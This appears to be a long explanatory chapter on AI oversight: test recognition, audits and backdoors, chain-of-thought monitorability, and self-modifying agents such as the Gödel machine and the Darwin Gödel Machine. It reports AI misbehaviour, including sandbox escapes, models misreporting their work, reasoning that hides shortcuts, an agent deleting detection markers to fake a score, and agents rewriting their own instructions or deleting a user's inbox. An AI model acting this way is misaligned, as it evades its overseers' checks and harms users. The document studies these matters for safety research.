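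A model's remarks are a poor measure of whether it recognises a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. That model mentioned being tested less often than its predecessor, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. *Section 4a* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in April 2026. It reports, based on the model's activations, that in about 29% of audit conversations the model privately considered that it might be in a test. This figure is not comparable with the 13%, which counted only open reactions.

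Later system cards suggest that the problem has grown. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's rate of test recognition as significant and added that the model did not always say when it recognised a test. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

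The same article reports a test in which models worked in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may respect limits better, but it also more often suspects that it is being tested, which could explain part of the drop. The two causes can't be separated from these rates alone. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, its own internal use of the models, outside testers and interpretability.

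A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another study in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour. Developers can also try to make their tests harder to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models identify a particular test, so that developers know which results to trust less.

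### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these weaknesses, behavioural tests have kept at least one major model from release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user.

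OpenAI could make this decision without knowing why the model behaved as it did. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. One possible cause is the effort to make models more persistent. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than earlier models to give up on a difficult task, and Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. A model might exceed its authority and misreport its work because it had a secret objective, or only because it had learned to finish its tasks by almost any means. The press reports mention no hidden objective, and they give no figures for how often the behaviour occurred in tests or would have occurred in real use.

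The decision also doesn't mean that OpenAI's released models were free of such behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, which was already out, and found it more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

### What a clean audit proves

If auditors can repeatedly get a model to show a behaviour, the model has that behaviour, whatever else they have missed. Showing that it has a particular aim requires more evidence, because several aims can lead to the same behaviour. The five biases left out of the replica's training are a good example of such evidence, since someone who knew the aim could have predicted how the model would treat them. A suspicion is much weaker evidence than either, as the harmless models in the sandbagging game show. Even a successful run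 in *AuditBench* could include nine wrong guesses.

An audit that finds nothing proves only that these auditors, with these methods and this access, found nothing. How reassuring that is depends on how often the same methods find something that is there. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective and that the audit never accuses a harmless model. If the audit finds 58% of hidden objectives, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, a clean result reduces the chance to

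0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

If it finds only 22%, as with the hardest models, the chance is still 8%. A developer with a new model doesn't know which of these rates applies, if either does.

Better auditing methods can raise the success rate, but not always to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

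The theorem concerns backdoors planted deliberately by someone with considerable control over the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 messages, each labelled according to whether it meets a secret condition, to train a model to give an insulting reply whenever a message meets that condition. A defender with 10,000 messages labelled in the same way can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the condition just as well. The attacker therefore cannot use labels to teach the model a condition that such a defender could not learn.

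In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and defender succeeded or failed together. But the defender must first obtain the labelled examples, for instance from an attack that has already happened. The result is about working out a secret condition from such examples, and an auditor who has none must first discover that a condition exists.

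## Reading a model's written reasoning

Auditors mostly examine a model before its release. Developers also want to notice misbehaviour as it happens once the model is in use. One way is to read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working on a problem, before it answers. Another AI model usually does the reading.

A model's written reasoning is in ordinary language, so nobody has to find the right coordinates first, as Nanda and colleagues had to for modular addition. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called this a unique opportunity to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that it might not last.

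### Why hard problems leave a trace in the text

A language model produces each token with one pass through its layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have calculated. One pass can therefore perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. To continue beyond that limit, the model has to write a token, which joins the rest of the text as input to the first layer on the next pass.

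Suppose each room in a building has a note naming the next room to visit, and a puzzle asks where a visitor will be after 12 moves. A three-layer network that can follow one note per layer covers three moves per pass, so it has to write down the rooms reached after moves 3, 6 and 9 before it can give the answer. Anyone who reads the text can see the route. If someone changes the room written after move 6, the network continues from the wrong room, so the text is part of the calculation and not a description added afterwards.

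A network that had learned to follow two notes per layer would need to write down only the room after move 6. One that had learned to follow four could give the answer immediately. How much a model has to write therefore depends on the model as well as the problem.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which a model's written reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task (METR, 2025).

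### Text that leaves out the real reasons

If a model can solve a problem in a single forward pass, it can write any plausible reasoning without affecting its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, then looked at the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

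The hint test may exaggerate the problem. As Exame also reports, Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Training that targets a model's answers can also change the style of its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, although the penalty did not apply there.

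Developers can also build models that do more of their reasoning in activations. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' design so that they can compute for longer before writing each token of reasoning. In the puzzle, going through the three layers twice before writing each room would have the same effect as following two notes per layer. The change seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave less for a monitor to read. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called an early press report about the technique confused but did not say what was wrong with it.

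The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how much it reveals. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. On most of the eight tasks, going from four loops to eight hardly changed how much the models wrote. Monitorability, or how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing, did change, but these changes did not correlate significantly with changes in length.

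### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so counting only the discussed ones would have overstated the improvement.

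A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds half the time and earns 1 point when it does, while a shortcut always earns the point. The penalty subtracts 0.8 points if the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
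| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than a shortcut the model mentions in its reasoning, so the penalty may prevent some shortcuts. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention earns more than either. Because training strengthens whatever earns the most reward, it can teach the model to hide shortcuts even if the training procedure wasn't designed to do so and the model has no desire to hide them.

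The same problem affects any measurement that people reward. If a factory pays its boiler operators a bonus for low pressure readings, they can get it by lowering the pressure or by tampering with the gauge. The factory can then no longer use the gauge to tell which they did.

Windows Central's *OpenAI study says punishing AI models for lying doesn't help* describes a deliberate experiment in 2025 in which OpenAI had seen this effect. GPT-4o read the reasoning that an unreleased model wrote while working on programming tasks. That reasoning openly described cheating, such as making a program end early to skip the work. Penalising such thoughts improved the model's behaviour in the short term, but some of the cheating continued and the model hid its intentions.

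OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since accidentally applied training signals to written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that it was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. OpenAI found that it had graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A small amount of accidental grading may therefore do little harm, but OpenAI still expects that a large enough amount would be harmful.

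The experiments with penalised outputs show that keeping rewards away from the reasoning is not a complete solution either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that rewards that fail to express what the developers want can also make the reasoning harder to monitor.

### What models can do without writing it down

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which presents measurements from the institute's tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends* reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. The institute's previous report on the subject, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), came out in May of that year and drew on 25 interviews with experts.

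One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working. The institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working, and rated each problem by the estimated time a strong competition student would take to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes of student time, while no earlier model had got beyond about 6, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

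Forty minutes of a student's mathematics is little compared with the long tasks that AI agents carry out, and most of that work presumably still has to be reasoned through in text. But deciding to take a shortcut may need far less thought, so a model could write pages of reasoning about a difficult task without writing down its decision to take one.

Models have also gained control over what their reasoning contains. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an earlier test from 2026, with more than 14,000 tasks that included instructions about the reasoning itself. For instance, a model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Most of the models succeeded less than 10% of the time, although they followed such instructions in their final answers 38–69% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR",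 noticed that it had used it and then used it four more times. OpenAI called the low scores good news, because a model that cannot control its reasoning might not be able to disguise it either.

That reassurance lasted only a few months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed 60.9% of the instructions about its reasoning when that reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1% of them and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Models have less control over longer reasoning. In the institute's own tests, recent models could leave out specified content more reliably than earlier ones, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. All these tests used explicit instructions, so they show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

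OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Tests by the institute and by developers have also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at evading monitors.

OpenAI looked for the causes in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in a November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The study found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. A better-pretrained model is like the network that can follow more notes per layer. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study also found effects from the models' design, later training and attempts to save computation.

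The link with pretraining makes the trend hard to stop. Developers can be more careful about what they penalize, but they are unlikely to give up better pretraining, which improves almost everything else a model does. The study also found that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. OpenAI's researchers therefore treat that control as an indirect sign of risk rather than evidence of deception.

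### What written reasoning still catches

Written reasoning has already helped people investigate a serious incident. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, led an investigation into how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Infobae, he wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. One layer of the system looks for patterns in activations, another uses AI models to read the reasoning and the agent's use of tools, and a third can investigate the whole transcript. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than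 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what had happened, and neither shows how much reading the reasoning contributed to the alerts.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured whether a monitor could, for example, detect that a change to the task had influenced a model's answer, or identify the process the model had used to reach it. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions. The models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

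A monitor can miss more violations when it is given more text. In a simulation by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the records that contained a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%, Exame reports. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. Persuasive justifications in the reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable, and two models from the same family may overlook the same problems.

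Fewer alerts can also be hard to interpret. Financial Express reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the warnings depended partly on the model's written reasoning, a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor would also have triggered fewer of them.

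### Proposals for keeping it readable

Some developers have promised to keep their monitors out of training. In a safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that monitoring written reasoning is one of its most effective techniques. Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their results as a training signal, and it urges other companies to keep reasoning readable too. OpenAI also aims not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning. The accidents show that companies also need procedures to check that they have kept such promises.

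A promise of this kind could also rule out a useful training method. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good answers. Process supervision may improve safety, but it may also require training on the reasoning. The brief says future research could favour it even if it reduces monitorability.

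Developers could also pay for more readable reasoning. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, it needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that answers millions of requests.

Other proposals would at least let outsiders see how much is being lost. Redwood Research wants independent evaluators to verify reports on "opaque serial depth", roughly the number of dependent steps a model can take without writing anything. In the puzzle, this is the number of moves per pass. The reports would also cover unreleased models, and evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, so a company would not have to reveal its designs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides monitoring into a chain of five conditions and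 proposes that developers publish an indicator for each. If several indicators worsen at once, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

None of these measures would make a model write down what it can work out in a single pass. OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but says its results for GPT-6 Astra also show the need for auditing methods that do not rely on written reasoning.

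### Comparison with a program's log

Ordinary programs also leave written records. A programmer can add an instruction that writes "order 512 sent" to a file, called a log, when the program sends that order. The log contains only what programmers chose to record, so it may omit the fact that would explain a failure. It can also be wrong. If the program writes the entry before sending the order, and the sending then fails, the log will show an order that was never sent. Even a correct log is of little use if nobody acts on it, as Knight Capital's ignored error messages showed.

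Written reasoning has one advantage over a log because, on hard problems, the text is part of how the model reaches its answer. Deleting a program's logging instructions normally leaves its other results unchanged, but a model could not finish the puzzle without writing down the rooms. The text may also reveal considerations that no programmer would have thought to log.

A program's log is more dependable than a model's written reasoning in other ways. A programmer decided what each line of the log means, and another programmer can find the instruction that produces it and check when it runs. No training procedure rewards the program for what its log contains, so a line keeps its meaning until someone edits the code, whereas any round of training can change what a model's written reasoning means, even if the developers didn't intend it to.

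Developers can log a trained system's actions too, using hand-written code that records every command the agent issues and every file it opens. Further training of the model does not change that code. The log shows what the agent did but not why, so monitors that also read the agent's reasoning usually catch more misbehavior. Developers can also trust the log only as far as they can keep the agent from editing it.

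## Agents that rewrite themselves: proof before each change or tests after it

An agent that can edit its own log may also be able to edit its code. People who rely on an agent that rewrites itself have to control what it becomes as well as what it does now. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers built in 2025, makes a change first and then tests the result.

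### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose initial software has two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the software, including to itself. The designers supply a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and axioms, which are statements the machine may use without proof. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and whatever the designers know about the environment.

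The searcher produces a candidate program to switch to, together with a proof about it. It can extend the proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so every line follows from the axioms. A routine then checks whether the last line has this form:

expected utility if the switch bit is 1 > expected utility if the switch bit is 0

The switch bit is a single memory cell that starts at 0. Setting it to 1 transfers control to the candidate program, which may rewrite all of the machine's software. While the bit is 0, the present software keeps running and searching for other changes. Because checking takes time, the theorem refers to a specified time slightly in the future, and the routine sets the bit only if enough time remains before then.

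The machine compares each change with continuing to search, so it does not always take the first improvement it finds. Suppose change A would raise expected utility from 100 to 110 but rule out change B, which the searcher would soon find and which would raise it to 120. Waiting is worth about 120, so if the axioms are correct, the machine cannot prove that A is better than waiting. Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes is optimal in this sense.

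The machine may rewrite any part of its software, even its utility function, but it must first prove that the change is better by the standard of its current utility function. People could check the proof behind every change, which nobody can do for a round of fine-tuning. But the proof applies only to the utility function as written, which may differ from what its designers meant. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine would earn most by repeating one rewarding action forever, and might delete its proof searcher to save time. Its designers would then have the problem Wiener warned about, in which a machine faithfully pursues the wrong purpose.

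### Why useful proofs are hard to find

The searcher runs programs that write proofs and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 1,000 steps to write the required proof, the search may take around 10²³ steps, or about three million years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. The machine may install a cleverer, faster searcher, but it has to find a proof first.

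The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit cannot be proved from its axioms. Schmidhuber concedes that in some environments it could never prove that any change is useful. He is less worried by Rice's theorem, because it concerns infinitely many possible inputs and the machine has a limited lifetime.

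Other improvements have easy proofs. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that it is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility. But most changes that people want to make to AI systems lack such easy proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer, so a faster theorem prover would not help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody could build a workable version of Schmidhuber's idea until powerful language-model agents arrived.

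### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty that arises when an agent that reasons by proof considers handing control to a successor that reasons from the same axioms.

Suppose that an agent acts only if its axioms prove that the action is safe. It could build a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove the following for any action b:

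If the successor does b, then the axioms prove that b is safe.

To approve the successor, the agent has to conclude that b really is safe. This takes one more step:

If the axioms prove that b is safe, then b is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step, even though it looks obvious. Whenever a system of axioms proves a statement of the form "if the axioms prove S, then S", it also proves S. So if the axioms proved, for every action, that the action is safe whenever they prove it safe, they would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement. That is of little use here, since a successor is worth building mainly for the actions that the first agent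 could not have worked out.

Schmidhuber's machine seems to face the same difficulty whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on what the new software will later prove. He argues that a proof of one change also covers all the later changes which that change affects. This is right if the machine can find such a proof, but Löb's theorem is a reason to doubt that it often can.

A stronger system of axioms can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms. But each generation would then need weaker axioms than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests allowing the successor to prove theorems but not to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that some proof-based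 agents can approve similar successors in suitably structured environments. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) explores axioms about knowledge and belief from which Löb's theorem does not follow.

Agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs avoid the obstacle, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to show that certain agents have no incentive to modify themselves. Its simplest proof concerns an agent that decides in advance what it will do in every possible situation. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. If only outward behaviour affects utility, the plan with self-modification cannot be better.

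A real agent cannot plan for every situation in advance, so it has to decide as each one arises. The proof for such an agent needs a further assumption, which amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call this "bold and unjustifiable" and try narrower assumptions. Even a complete result of this kind would show only that an agent keeps the properties it starts with, so its designers would still have to choose the right ones.

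### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proofs with experiments. Their system develops coding agents, each made of a language model and the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The model's weights stay fixed and only the code changes.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring but leaving every agent some chance. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which produces a new agent. The new agent then attempts benchmark tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

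One of the most productive changes was a simple editing tool. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but a descendant could replace one chosen piece of text. The tool makes no change if that text is missing or appears more than once. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best.

The archive helped because improvement was not steady. Two of the changes that led to the best agent, in rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score at first. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest version instead, a bad change made later progress harder. When they used the original agent to make every change, the gains soon tapered off.

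The table compares the first agent with the best one after 80 rounds. SWE-bench consists of problems in real Python software, and Polyglot covers several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a different model (o3-mini) | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
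| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score exaggerates the improvement. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. It also showed gains with other models and on a benchmark that was new to it. Luck in the selection cannot explain those gains, so much of the improvement must be real. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the best human-designed, open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked at the time. The run took about two weeks.

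These changes are much easier to inspect than those from fine-tuning. Each one is an edit to a program that a person can read, and the archive records which parent agent it came from, so someone who dislikes an edit can go back to that parent. Reading the edits still doesn't show why the language model works better with one tool than with another.

### The agent that removed the evidence

A benchmark score can also rise for the wrong reason. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues gave their system the goal of preventing these fake tool calls.

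To detect false reports of tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records of real tool use. If the model imitated such a record in its own text, it would copy the markers too, and a checking function would find them. Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 through genuine improvements. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two changes, without solving the problem, because it removed the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone and the function found nothing.

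The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents during self-modification, and found this kind of gaming more frequent when the function was visible. But even with it hidden, the agents could still rewrite the code that produced the evidence. This particular trick would have failed if code outside the agents' reach had written the markers.

The Gödel machine could have removed the markers only after proving that doing so would raise its utility. A higher test score would not have been enough. But if the designers had defined utility as the checking function's score, that proof might have been easy to find.

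### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left this for future work, and others have since worked on it. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents (2026), in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two further variations. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. It could rank an agent that scores 30% and has descendants at 50% above one that scores 40% and has descendants at 35%. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, which leaves less opportunity to test a new version before it starts work.

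Agents that change their own instructions have also reached ordinary users. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) collects reports about OpenClaw, which passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. One OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed the effect for two weeks. Another was told to ask before acting on a user's email, but when its working memory filled up, it discarded that instruction along with other text and began deleting the inbox. Users can also install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which let an agent change its settings, prompts and memory without asking.

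These individual reports do not show how often such failures happen. In both incidents, the safeguard was text that the agent could change or lose while running. A separate program that blocked every deletion until the user clicked a button would have kept working after the agent lost the order.

### What makes a system open-ended

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers wanted it to be open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this idea an exact definition. A system produces a series of things, such as programs or aircraft designs, and an observer tries to predict them. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

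Novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The longer an observer watches, the better it predicts any given item, but if it stops watching, it will find some later items harder and harder to predict.

A marker that moves one square north or south on each toss of a coin satisfies both conditions. The observer's best guess for any later position is the last one seen, and the expected squared error is T − t, the number of tosses between the two. After 10 tosses, the error is 10 for the 20th position and 20 for the 30th, so it is larger for positions further ahead. After 15 tosses, the error for the 20th position has fallen to 5. The marker therefore strictly meets the definition of open-ended, although few people would find its path interesting. Hughes and colleagues leave the observer to choose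 an error measure that reflects what is worth learning.

A television that shows only random noise is not open-ended, because the observer soon learns all there is to know about it. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is no longer learnable, since earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from it, and a far more knowledgeable being might find nothing new in it.

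Some systems are open-ended only within a narrow field or for a limited time. During training, the Go program AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could then learn from them. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before the novelty began to level off.

### Arguments that open-endedness costs control

Open-ended AI is by definition harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues argue that unpredictability is therefore part of its structure, and that a system judged safe today may later produce something dangerous. Hughes and colleagues likewise call such systems "increasingly unpredictable by design". They add that people who can no longer understand what a system produces cannot guide it well, but that the system is then no longer open-ended for them either. An open-ended system therefore has to remain partly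 understandable, but an observer can learn to predict its products better without learning how it makes them.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue that open-ended search is hard to control because people steer it only indirectly. Instead of rewarding something close to the wanted result, as in ordinary training, the designer sets up conditions that may lead to interesting results, much as a regulator sets rules for an economy. The agents that emerge may pursue aims of their own. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, but it produced people who use birth control and devote their lives to art. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what people value depends on such departures from what the process rewarded, so preventing them altogether might also prevent the best results.

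Ecoffet and colleagues give historical examples of both success and failure. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and made foxes tame within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. One difference is that breeders decide which animals reproduce, which nobody could do for toads in the wild. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether creativity and control can be reconciled.

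Bieger, Thórisson and Wang conclude in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) that mathematical guarantees of safety are impossible for a general AI, because a learning system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design, and nobody can foresee its experience in an unknown environment. They recommend raising it carefully instead. It would start with little knowledge, like a baby, and its makers could teach it peaceful ways of reaching its goals, watch for warning signs and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with.

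The conclusion about guarantees is too broad, because a proof can cover every possible experience. The seL4 proof holds whatever user programs do, and Samuel's checkers program could learn only how to rank legal moves. The argument holds for properties that depend on an environment nobody has described, such as whether a system will do more good than harm. For those properties, the system's makers have to rely on something like upbringing. Anthropic's training on advice and stories about well-behaved AIs is a modern form of upbringing, and it has partly worked. The harmless early stage is less realistic today, since the first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine already ran on a model that had learned from an enormous amount of text.

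Stephen Wolfram, who studies simple programs with complicated behaviour, reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that some programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run every step. An AI that made full use of computation would therefore do things nobody could foresee.

His best-known example, rule 30, works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a pattern that looks largely random. But the pattern can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction, so anyone can tell without running the program that after 1,000 steps, every cell more than 1,000 places from the start will be white. Even when irreducibility limits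 predictions of the details, it can still be possible to prove that some things will never happen.

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system faces a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural but do not prove that it is. Their evidence is OpenClaw, whose public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw.

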